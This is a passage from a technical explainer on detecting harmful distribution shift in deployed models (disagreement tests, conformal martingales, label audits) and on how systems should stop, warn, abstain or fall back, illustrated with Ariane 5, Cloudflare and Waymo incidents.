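One such sign is that other models fit the old data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs. Suppose a lender predicts repayment using only an income cut-off. In the past, everyone who earned less than $30,000 defaulted, everyone who earned more than $40,000 repaid, and nobody's income was in between. The model's cut-off is $35,000, but $31,000 would fit the old data just as well.

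If the new applicants earn between $32,000 and $34,000, the lower cut-off gives the opposite prediction from the model for all of them, and the old data don't show whether they will repay. If the new applicants earn $200,000, every cut-off that fits the old data gives the same prediction as the model, so a test based on disagreement raises no alarm, even if no past applicant earned that much. An ordinary OOD detector would probably flag them. Which response is better depends on whether repayment really follows an income cut-off. The "knows what it knows" learner relies on a similar assumption.

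Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test called the Detectron on this idea:

1. It trains a new classifier of the same type as the original to give the right answers on the old data and to contradict the original on the new inputs.
2. It trains more classifiers, each aimed at the new inputs that no earlier one managed to contradict, and records the share of inputs that at least one classifier contradicts.
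3. It does the same with a batch of familiar inputs from outside the training set, and raises an alarm if the share for the new batch is significantly higher.

With N classes, the loss for contradicting the original's answer f(x) is

−(1/(N − 1)) × (sum of log g_c(x) over every class c except f(x))

where g_c(x) is the probability that the new classifier gives to class c. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives no probability to the original answer and spreads it evenly over the rest. Each new input has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the new batch. With 20 new inputs, contradicting all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than one correct answer on the old data, so the classifier should learn to contradict only where this costs it nothing.

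Ginsberg and colleagues prove that sufficiently frequent disagreement implies a shift. Take a classifier that agrees with the original on the old data, and compare how often the two disagree on n fresh new inputs and on n fresh familiar ones. If nothing has changed, symmetry makes each side equally likely to have more disagreements, and sometimes they tie. The chance that the new side has more is then at most

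½ × (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 41%. If the true chance is higher, the inputs must have changed.

The proof has two practical gaps. It requires inputs that the new classifier didn't train on, but a batch of 20 is too small to hold many back, so the actual test measures disagreement on the same inputs the new classifier trained on. The proof also shows only that the inputs have changed, not that the model has become less accurate, because two models can disagree on inputs that the original gets right. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron nevertheless outperformed earlier tests, particularly with as few as ten new examples.

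### Disagreement without retraining

The Detectron requires an engineer to keep the training data, which is sometimes unacceptable for private records, and to train new classifiers for every batch, which is slow for large models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. The engineer trains the model once with a Bayesian last layer, which represents many plausible sets of weights for that layer. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of answers from this layer, compares each with the model's usual answers, and keeps the highest rate of disagreement.

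It first does this for many batches of familiar inputs. If, for example, 95% of those batches have a maximum below 12%, a new batch at 18% raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, a new batch should exceed 12% about 5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true answers. They tested it on heart disease data from several hospitals, two image collections, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with earlier methods.

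Because D3M varies only the last layer, its alternative answers mostly agree with the original ones. To get more variety, it picks each alternative answer at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. An answer with 90% confidence then changes in about one draw out of ten, so D3M partly measures low confidence. A model that is confidently wrong about the new inputs may produce very little disagreement.

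CALD is a more recent variant for *prior-fitted networks* (PFNs), which developers train on millions of artificial tables. A user gives the trained model a real table with labeled rows, and the model makes predictions for new rows without further training. A disagreement method therefore has no ordinary training run to repeat. CALD adjusts only the final part of the network, for 50 short steps, training it to stay correct on a small labeled set of familiar cases, the *anchor*, while contradicting the model's original answers on the new batch.

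CALD then measures the loss on the anchor. If the new inputs resemble the anchor cases, contradicting them tends to make the answers on the anchor worse too, so the loss stays high. If the new inputs are different, the two goals hardly interfere with each other and the loss falls. CALD therefore flags a batch when the anchor loss is unusually low compared with the results for familiar batches.

The false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of familiar batches used for comparison. With α = 5% and K = 50, this limit is about 7%. In checks on six datasets with no shift, the average rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%, although a few individual results slightly exceeded 7%.

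### How well CALD separates harm from novelty

The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts, in batches of 128 inputs. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. They used two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared CALD with 15 simpler detectors. Averaging the reported rates over each group of seven gives:

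| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| A version of MMD | 94% | 17% |

The MMD test detected nearly every harmful shift because it raised an alarm about nearly everything. CALD was more selective. On census data where the shift had *improved* accuracy by 9.4 points, it raised no alarms, while 12 of the 15 other detectors raised one on every batch. But it almost always raised false alarms on two other harmless shifts, in bank marketing and in hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. CALD is much more elaborate than the plain confidence score but seems to offer only a modest improvement. The confidence score requires no extra training steps, and it did about as well on harmful shifts and not much worse on harmless ones.

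The false alarm guarantee also does not cover these results, because the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted. A single fixed learning rate, which the guarantee does cover, gave almost the same AUROC on average, but in individual cases the AUROC was as much as 0.23 lower or 0.32 higher.

A further theorem states that the anchor loss is lower on average after a shift than without one, but it applies only when the shift is so severe that the network's features for new and familiar inputs are nearly unrelated. The researchers estimated this condition on ten of their datasets, and none satisfied it. They did find the mechanism behind the proof on nine of the ten: the two goals conflict less when the inputs have shifted. So there is some evidence for why CALD works on moderate shifts, but no guarantee that it will.

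The researchers got better results by raising an alarm only when the anchor loss was low and the model's confidence had also dropped. With TabPFN and one fixed setting, the share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts detected fell only from 80% to 77%. This method would fail if the model were overconfident, because its confidence would not drop when it should.

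### Training a second model to predict errors

An engineer can also train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. Predicting errors is sometimes easier than the original task. For example, if a model that estimates house prices does badly on one type of house, the second model only has to recognize that type, not estimate its price.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such an *error estimator* to count bad predictions. The method sets two thresholds on old data with known answers. One defines a large true error, and the other defines a predicted error large enough for the system to flag the input. The method chooses the pair that catches as many large errors as possible while ensuring that at most 20% of the flagged inputs have small true errors. In use, the system tracks the share of inputs it flags and raises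 an alarm once that share exceeds the old rate of large errors plus a tolerance, after allowing for a margin of error. This margin comes from a *confidence sequence*, which is valid at all times simultaneously, so the system can check after each input without accumulating false alarms.

The estimator doesn't need to be very good. In experiments on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it never explained more than 30% of the variation in errors, but it still caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. After the shifts, the share of wrong flags almost always stayed below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%. The researchers created these shifts by removing most of one group from the first model's training data and later bringing the group back. As they describe it, they thinned only that data, so the estimator had probably seen labeled examples of the missing group. A lender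 with no Portuguese loans would have no such examples for its estimator to learn from.

The limit on false alarms assumes that the share of inputs the estimator flags despite their small errors doesn't rise. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, and argue that a large one would require a shift aimed at precisely those inputs. But a more ordinary shift might be enough. Suppose the loan model is equally accurate for all ages, but the estimator wrongly flags 10% of applicants under 25 and 1% of the others. If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40%, wrong flags rise from 1.9% to 4.6% of all applicants. With a small tolerance, the lender would get an alarm about a harmless change.

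### Allowing for an expected change in the mix

A conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence against the claim that nothing has changed, would also raise an alarm about the extra young applicants, whether or not the shift was harmful. In 2025, Prinster and colleagues proposed *weighted* conformal test martingales. According to Solozobov's summary, these adapt to mild covariate shifts, detect harmful shifts quickly, and classify the harmful ones as either concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts.

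Weighting compares each new input with past inputs as they would have looked under the new mix. Suppose that ten of 100 past applicants are under 25, and all ten have higher strangeness scores than anyone older. A new young applicant who is about as strange as the typical young one ranks with the top six out of 101, for a p-value of 6%. If many such applicants arrive, the bettor wins. The same importance weights as before, four for each young past applicant and two thirds for each older one, adjust the comparison to a mix in which 40% of applicants are young. The p-value becomes (5 × 4 + 4) / (10 × 4 + 90 × ⅔ + 4), or 23%, which is unremarkable. The bettor no longer profits from the change in ages, so if the bets keep winning, something else has changed.

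The proof about concept shift applies to this approach too. The monitor can diagnose concept shift only if its scores depend on correct answers, so that part of the method can't be used until labels are available. A shift that the weights can explain can still be harmful. The influx that raised the lender's error rate from 6.5% to 11% was a shift of this kind.

### A changed population or a broken pipeline

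Changes in the inputs may also come from the software that prepares them. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Alternatively, a fault in combining two tables may have replaced some customers' listening figures with zeros, and those customers are no more likely to cancel than before. The recorded figures can look the same in both cases.

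Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels usually assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old customers with little activity. *Optimal transport* pairs each new record with a similar old one and keeps the old answer, which makes sense if the customers are the same and only the records have changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared each method's estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with the true value. The average errors were:

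| What changed | Assume no loss of accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records, through the fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, its estimate was worse than assuming that the model's accuracy hadn't changed.

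They propose recording what the pipeline does, such as whether each attempt to combine tables succeeded. Engineers can then reproduce the same fault in old data with known answers, adjust the mix of customers, and measure the model's accuracy on the result. By repeating the test without the fault, they can also estimate how much a repair would improve accuracy. Treating the fault and the change in customers separately generally improved both estimates in their experiments, although all the faults were simulated. The method can reproduce only faults that appear in the engineers' records. Because it relies on old answers, it would also miss a real change in why customers leave.

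### Testable learning with distribution shift

All of these methods can accept a batch on which the model does badly. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, asked when a system can rule this out. Their learner receives labeled examples from the old distribution and unlabeled inputs from the new one. It may either reject the new inputs or accept them and output a classifier, and it must satisfy two conditions:

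- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the new inputs follow the old distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything. The definition assumes nothing about the new inputs, which may even come from an opponent. But it allows the learner to reject a harmless shift, so it protects against missed harm more than against false alarms.

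This works for *halfspaces* through the origin, a simple class in which the answer is "yes" if a weighted sum of the features is positive and "no" otherwise. With two features, the boundary is a straight line through the center of the data. Suppose the learner has found the true line to within 3.6 degrees. Its answers can then be wrong only in the narrow wedges between its line and the true one, which contain 2% of the old inputs if those are spread evenly in all directions. The direction of the error is unknown, so the learner checks whether the new inputs are concentrated in *any* wedge of this size. If 30% of them might lie in one, it rejects. Inputs far from the line are safe however unusual they are, because every plausible line gives the same answer for them.

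Klivans and colleagues prove that this approach works in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features and with 1/ε. They assume the old inputs have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction, and a *log-concave* distribution, which roughly means a single peak with tails that fall off quickly, like a bell curve. Incomes would at least need rescaling to fit these assumptions. The theorem also requires on the order of d⁴/(ε²δ) new inputs for d features. For ten features, an error of 10% and δ = 5%, that is 20 million times an unspecified constant.

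The assumption about the labels matters more. In the simplest version, one halfspace gives every correct answer in both the old and the new data, which rules out concept shift. In the general version, the guarantee limits the error to a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the smallest combined error on the old and new data that any single halfspace can achieve. If no halfspace fits both sets of data well, λ is large and the guarantee is nearly useless. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ. Measuring λ requires labels for the new data.

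Later work made the tests more useful but also found limits. The learners in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) also accept many harmless shifts, as long as the new inputs have certain mild properties. They separate testing from training, so a hospital could test a model that another organization trained. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves a limit for halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the center. It shows that a broad family of algorithms, those that use the data only through estimated averages, need more than polynomial time unless the old data contain a reasonable share of both answers. For example, a lender whose past customers almost all repaid has little evidence of where the boundary lies, and new applicants may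 fall on the other side of it.

The proven results cover halfspaces, decision trees and other simple rules, under idealized assumptions about the old inputs. They don't extend to the large neural networks that engineers most want guarantees for.

### What a few labels are worth

Given how much these methods have to assume, it is worth asking how many correct answers would settle the matter directly. Suppose a model was 90% accurate and its owner wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 80%. The owner picks n recent cases at random, finds the correct answer for each, and raises an alarm if the model got too many wrong. A standard approximation gives

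n ≈ ((z_α × √(0.9 × 0.1) + z_β × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))²

where α is the false alarm rate, β is the chance of missing the fall, and z_α is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of a miss, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, so n is about 101. Errors come in whole numbers, which raises the exact requirement a little:

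| False alarm rate | Chance of missing the fall | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 110 |
| 5% | 5% | about 140 |
| 1% | 1% | about 275 |

An audit of 110 cases raises an alarm at 17 or more errors. A model that is still 90% accurate makes 11 errors on average and triggers a false alarm in 4.7% of audits. A model that has fallen to 80% accuracy makes 22 errors on average and triggers no alarm in 9.1% of audits.

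The number of cases needed depends on the size of the drop in accuracy. Distinguishing 90% from 89% at the same error rates as in the second row takes about 8,000 cases. The number doesn't depend on how many features the inputs have, or on whether the cause was covariate shift, concept shift or a broken pipeline.

Checking the cases one at a time roughly halves the work. In the statistician Abraham Wald's method, the owner starts with a score of 1, doubles it for each error, and multiplies it by 8/9 for each correct answer. Each factor is the probability of that result at 80% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. A score above 18 raises an alarm, so five errors at the start would end the audit. A score below 0.105 means that the model passes. With these thresholds, the audit raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when accuracy is 90% and misses a drop to 80% about 10% of the time.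 It takes about 55 cases on average at either accuracy.

In many settings, people can collect 110 labels quickly. A doctor can reread 110 scans in a few days, and a support team can check 110 chatbot answers in an afternoon. The lender has to wait longer, because a default may take eighteen months to appear. Early signs such as a missed first payment appear sooner, but they aren't quite the same as a default. The lender also learns the outcome only for applicants it accepted, so an audit of existing loans won't reveal whether the model has started to reject good customers from Portugal. To find out, the lender would have to grant loans to some randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise turn down.

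## Should software stop, warn or carry on when it meets unfamiliar inputs?

A system can detect a bad input, report an error and still fail because of how it responds. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed this way on June 4, 1996, and broke up 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. The Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), explains the cause.

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, computers that measure orientation and motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the instruments before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed a quick restart on Ariane 4 if the countdown stopped at the last moment. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that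 the two rockets would share software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a whole number with a limited range. Ariane 4 could not exceed the limit in its first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as quickly. The engineers had identified seven variables that might make such a conversion fail, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within 80% of its capacity, and because they thought these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that they had checked this belief against any trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the software with it.

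The conversion raised an error in flight. The specification required a unit to respond to any error by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed 0.05 seconds later. The active unit reported its failure by sending diagnostic data, but the main computer then failed silently by treating that data as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

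The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, which would probably leave the second unit working. But a number too large for the software will stop every copy of it. The Board concluded that shutting down the processors was ultimately fatal, and recommended that sensors always send their best estimates. That would very likely have saved this flight, since the rocket no longer needed the result of the failed calculation.

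### Fail-fast parts in a fault-tolerant system

The case for stopping predates the Ariane 5 failure. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, calls a module *fail-fast* if it either works correctly or stops. Such a module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and signals a failure as soon as one is wrong. This gives an error little time to spread and makes its cause easier to find.

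A *fault-tolerant* system keeps working when some of its parts fail, and those parts can be fail-fast. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built fault-tolerant systems out of fail-fast modules with backups. When a module stopped, its backup took over, and users noticed at most a short delay. Without a backup, stopping could interrupt work for much longer. In Gray's example of a large conventional system, a simple fault led to a 90-minute outage, mostly because the terminal network and its users took a long time to resume work.

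Gray also measured how often a backup could complete an operation that had stopped the first module. He examined error logs from several dozen systems, looking at faults in the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the backup. The others probably depended on temporary conditions, such as the exact timing of two events, which had changed by the time the backup tried again.

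A backup receives the same unfamiliar input as the program it replaces. Gray acknowledges that two copies of a program running in step will fail in exactly the same way, and this happened to the two units on Ariane 5. His result also comes from mature software, after most of the repeatable bugs that ordinary inputs trigger had been fixed. Engineers who want a backup to handle unfamiliar inputs therefore need one that uses a different method, such as the heapsort that introsort switches to when quicksort takes too long.

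Stopping works best when a wrong result would do more harm than no result, the system can wait safely for a repair (a rocket in flight can't), and someone is available to fix the fault. The lender's program meets these conditions when it receives "forty thousand", as long as it rejects only that application and continues with the next. RFC 9413 recommends that programs expose this kind of fault.

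### Continuing after an error

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) tested the opposite policy. They built a compiler that adds checks for reads and writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The compiled program discards invalid writes, makes up values for invalid reads, and continues running.

One of their tests used Mutt, an email program that sometimes has to convert the name of a mail folder into another character format. Its programmers assumed that conversion could at most double a name's length, but the true maximum is 7/3 of the original. A 30-byte name might need 70 bytes, while Mutt set aside only 60. An ordinary version of Mutt crashed on such names. A version that stopped at the first memory error exited before users could read any email. The version that continued cut the name short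 and sent the mail server a request for a folder that didn't exist. The server returned an error that Mutt could handle, and users could still read their other folders.

All the servers in the study kept serving users through attacks on their known memory errors. Rinard and colleagues say this is largely because a mistake in one request rarely affects the next. They expect the method to work less well for numerical programs, where one wrong value can affect much of the calculation. The lender's program falls between the two. If it fills in an invented income for one applicant, the next applicant's score is unaffected, but the false income may enter the data that engineers later use to retrain the model.

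Rinard and colleagues describe two other drawbacks of the policy. A program that continues after an error may do something its programmers never anticipated. Programmers may also put less effort into fixing errors if they expect the compiler to deal with the consequences. The compiler can record each error in a log, but this serves as a warning only if somebody reads it.

Some systems have no neutral option. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor suggests that its model is unreliable. A delivery drone that switches off will fall, and one that lands immediately may come down on a busy road.

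### One oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025, after a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate rows in a file it used to recognize bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the software then crashed and returned errors.

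The newer of two programs that handled traffic responded this way. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the older one returned no errors but gave visitors a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked traffic with low scores blocked real people. The older program's response was clearly better for websites without such rules, but for the others it replaced an obvious failure with one that looked like a wave of bots.

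Either program could instead have rejected the new file and kept using the previous one. Cloudflare distributed a new version every five minutes, so the old one would have been only slightly out of date. A check for duplicate rows could also have stopped the file before it reached any machine. The size limit was a valid precondition, but the software handled oversized files badly.

### When to abstain

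If a system can hand a case to a person or a simpler program, engineers can compare the expected costs of answering and abstaining. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong and C the cost of an error. Answering then has an expected cost of p × C. If abstaining costs A, the system should abstain when

p × C > A, or p > A / C

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the lender $1,000 and a manual review costs $100. The program should send an application to a reviewer when its own chance of error is above 10%. (Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed it for machines that read characters.)

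Reviewers make mistakes too. If r is their error rate, abstaining costs A + r × C, and the condition becomes

p − r > A / C

If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the lender's threshold rises from 10% to 15%. When errors are extremely harmful, A / C is close to zero, so the system should abstain whenever the alternative is even slightly more reliable than the model.

The rule requires an accurate p, but p is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The loan program gave the 400-year-old applicant a default risk of two in a million. Using that figure, the expected cost of approving the loan is 0.2 cents, so the rule would never trigger a review. Sinha and colleagues note that keeping a model's confidence in line with its accuracy is generally difficult after a distribution shift.

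An inaccurate confidence estimate can still be useful if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) summarizes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the stated probabilities did not match actual accuracy, but higher probabilities still tended to go with correct answers. An engineer could use labeled cases to find the confidence level below which errors become too common. However, those cases come from the old distribution, so the level may be wrong for new kinds of input.

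Another approach is to estimate p from an OOD detector. If u is the chance that an input is unfamiliar, p₀ the model's error rate on familiar inputs and p₁ its error rate on unfamiliar ones, then

p = (1 − u) × p₀ + u × p₁

The lender can measure p₀ and may be able to estimate u, but it has no data on p₁ until it learns the outcomes of some unfamiliar cases.

One way to get these data is to explore cautiously. Plaut describes a theoretical result for a system that can either follow its trained policy or use a safe fallback that earns no reward. The system tries its policy only on inputs close to familiar ones, and learns where the policy stops being worthwhile. Over time, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choice between the two. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, that results worsen gradually as inputs become less familiar, and that the system can measure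 how unfamiliar an input is. A lender could apply the idea by first approving a few Portuguese applicants who otherwise resemble its existing customers.

### What an alarm is worth

To decide how to respond to an alarm, the lender needs to know how likely it is to be genuine. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of genuine alarms = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

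For the detector in the earlier example, with 95% detection, 5% false alarms and one unfamiliar input in 1,000, this is 1.9%.

These alarms may not justify any reviews. Suppose the loan model is wrong about 5% of familiar applicants. Even if it were wrong about every unfamiliar one, it would be wrong about only 6.8% of flagged applicants, well below the 15% threshold. The lender should therefore ignore these alarms unless an error costs far more than $1,000.

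A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more unfamiliar inputs. The table assumes that the detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and that each reviewer can check 96 cases in an eight-hour day, at five minutes each:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms per 100,000 inputs | Genuine alarms | Reviewers for 100,000 inputs a day |
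|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5,090 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1% | 83% | 1,082 | 7.7% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 158 | 37% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 43 | 77% | 1, half-time |

With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the right response depends on the missing number p₁, the model's error rate on unfamiliar applicants. If p₁ is 10%, the model's error rate on flagged applicants is about 7%, and the lender should use its answers. If p₁ is 50%, the error rate on flagged applicants is about 22%, and the lender should review those applicants.

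Adding a second detector can help more than setting a stricter threshold. If two detectors each catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones, and their mistakes are independent, raising an alarm only when both flag an input gives about 340 alarms per 100,000 inputs. Of these alarms, 27% are correct, and the pair still catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs. But two detectors that use the same features of the same model will often make the same mistakes, which removes much of this benefit.

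These figures also assume that unfamiliar inputs remain rare. If a sudden shift makes 30% of inputs unfamiliar, the detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate will flag about 17,400 of every 100,000 inputs. Nearly all of those alarms will be genuine, but the lender will need about 180 reviewers instead of two. So the lender should decide in advance what to do when there are too many alarms to check, such as pausing automatic approvals.

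### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a staffing problem of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars had a rule to treat intersections with dark lights as four-way stops, and they could also ask staff to confirm that a choice was safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

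*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Photographs discussed by Stanford CIS, a research center on law and technology, showed some robotaxis blocking others. Stopping to request help is a reasonable precaution for one car, but when many cars do it at once, they can block each other and everyone else on the road.

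The cars could recognise a dark traffic light, but a city full of them was unfamiliar. In the terms used for the loan applicants, the inputs had changed in frequency, and a policy that handled each car separately could not account for this. Waymo eventually instructed the whole fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It later announced an update to give cars more information about regional power cuts. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is hard to judge how many more staff would have prevented the backlog.

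### Language models that can quit or ask for help

A system that requests help only when it needs it makes less work for staff. Plaut's team tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a program controls a character that must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved it elsewhere, the character avoided every obstacle but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall.

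The team then allowed the program to hand control to an expert. Two simple methods for deciding when to do so worked best. One handed over control when the program's most likely action had a low probability. The other did so with a fixed chance at every step, which made a handover more likely the longer an attempt lasted. More elaborate OOD detectors did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut notes that the second method worked only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong action had been dangerous, the handover would often have come too late.

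In another experiment, the team gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. A separate language model scored their safety, on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness. Telling the models to quit in certain risky situations raised their average safety score by 0.40 points and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The team did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the option to quit made the difference or whether any reminder about safety would have done so.

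### Combining several safeguards

Since no single check catches every kind of change, engineers usually combine several. For the lender, the main ones would be:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range checks | "Forty thousand" as an income, or an age of 400 | Plausible values, and changes in proportions |
| A declared operating domain | Applicants from Portugal, if the lender has declared that the model is for other countries | Gaps in the data for countries within the domain |
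| A shift detector | The rise in applicants under 25 | Pure concept shift |
| An audit with known answers | A large drop in accuracy, whatever the cause | Rare errors, and changes since the latest known outcomes |

Type and range checks depend on the right limits. A maximum age of 95 would reject a genuine 97-year-old, and the Ariane engineers wrongly thought a variable could not exceed its limit. Engineers should also check each file as a whole, including its row count, share of missing values and number of duplicates. If one income in 1,000 is unreadable, the program can reject that application. If half are unreadable, the supplier has probably changed the format, and the lender should stop the import.

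Declaring an operating domain requires engineers to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted this declaration to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because it would have exposed the conflict between the software and the new trajectory. Once a system leaves its domain, engineers can no longer rely on the evidence that it is safe, but Hodge and colleagues point out that it may still operate safely. Strict limits therefore make a system less useful, since it has to refuse some work it could do well.

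Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how to respond to each type of alarm, since a blurred road sign may need a different response from a completely new one. A car could slow down and look again at the blurred sign, but a second look wouldn't help with the new one. The response should also depend on the consequences of an error. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone that fails to recognize a rare bird in the distance can probably continue, but one that fails to recognize a nearby tree can't.

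Shift detectors need graded responses because many of their alarms concern harmless changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found a highly significant change, yet none of the changes mattered in practice. For risk models, he suggests more manual reviews, a more conservative lending policy, a committee review and, in serious cases, a return to an earlier model. But when he tested a combined severity score on 11 years of loans, ordinary changes over time pushed it to its maximum in the later years. A lender that compared every year with the same old reference would eventually stay at the highest alert level permanently.

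An alarm about a harmful shift could trigger an audit of about 110 cases, which would cost less than retraining the model and might show that nothing is wrong. If the answers take eighteen months to arrive, the lender will have to act before it knows whether anything is wrong.

### Fallbacks

A good fallback depends on fewer assumptions than the model it replaces. The lender could send applications to a person or use a short list of rules, such as approving only small loans to applicants with low debt. Both options would lose some business but would not rely on the model's learned weights. They could still receive the same bad inputs as the model. If a faulty file has turned every debt into zero, the rules, like the model, will approve applicants they should reject.

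Hodge and colleagues describe several fallbacks for autonomous systems. One design pairs a learned controller with a simpler safety controller. The system calculates which states it could soon reach, and the safety controller takes over if any of them looks dangerous. Newer designs, such as FORTRESS, use large pretrained models to propose a fallback when a robot encounters something unexpected. FORTRESS accepts a plan if it stays well away from known types of failure. This is more flexible than a fixed rule such as "stop and wait", but a new type of danger may not be on the list of known failures.

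Engineers also need to test the fallback, since the system may use it only a few times a year. A drone's emergency landing, for example, has to work with whichever sensors are still reliable. The lender could send 1% of ordinary applications through its manual process to keep reviewers in practice and measure their error rate r.

### Retraining and adaptation

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for a lasting shift, but if a broken pipeline caused the shift, the new model learns from faulty records. In the music service's example, where a fault replaced some customers' listening time with zeros, a retrained model might learn that zero listening is normal for loyal customers. Once the fault was repaired, the model would underestimate how many truly inactive customers were about to cancel. Engineers should therefore look for a fault before they retrain.

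Retraining can also raise overall accuracy while making the model worse for a small group. If accuracy rises by 5 percentage points for the 40% of applicants under 25 and falls by 20 points for the 2% from Portugal, overall accuracy still rises by 1.6 points. Sinha and colleagues warn that adding recent data may do little to reduce very rare failures, and that the model may learn patterns that hold only in that data. They suggest collecting varied examples and training for good performance on every group or task.

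Hodge and colleagues argue that after a major shift, engineers of safety-critical systems must return to the start of development, revise the operating domain and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. A model that adapts continuously can drift away from the behavior engineers tested, even if no single update looks significant.

Gray found a similar dilemma in ordinary software. About a third of the failures in his data came from new products whose faults were still being worked out, which is a reason to leave a working system alone. But a Tandem study found that many outages came from known bugs whose fixes had not reached the customer. One compromise is to run the old and retrained models on the same inputs without using the retrained model's answers, then switch over gradually and keep the old version ready.

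### Monitoring duties in the EU

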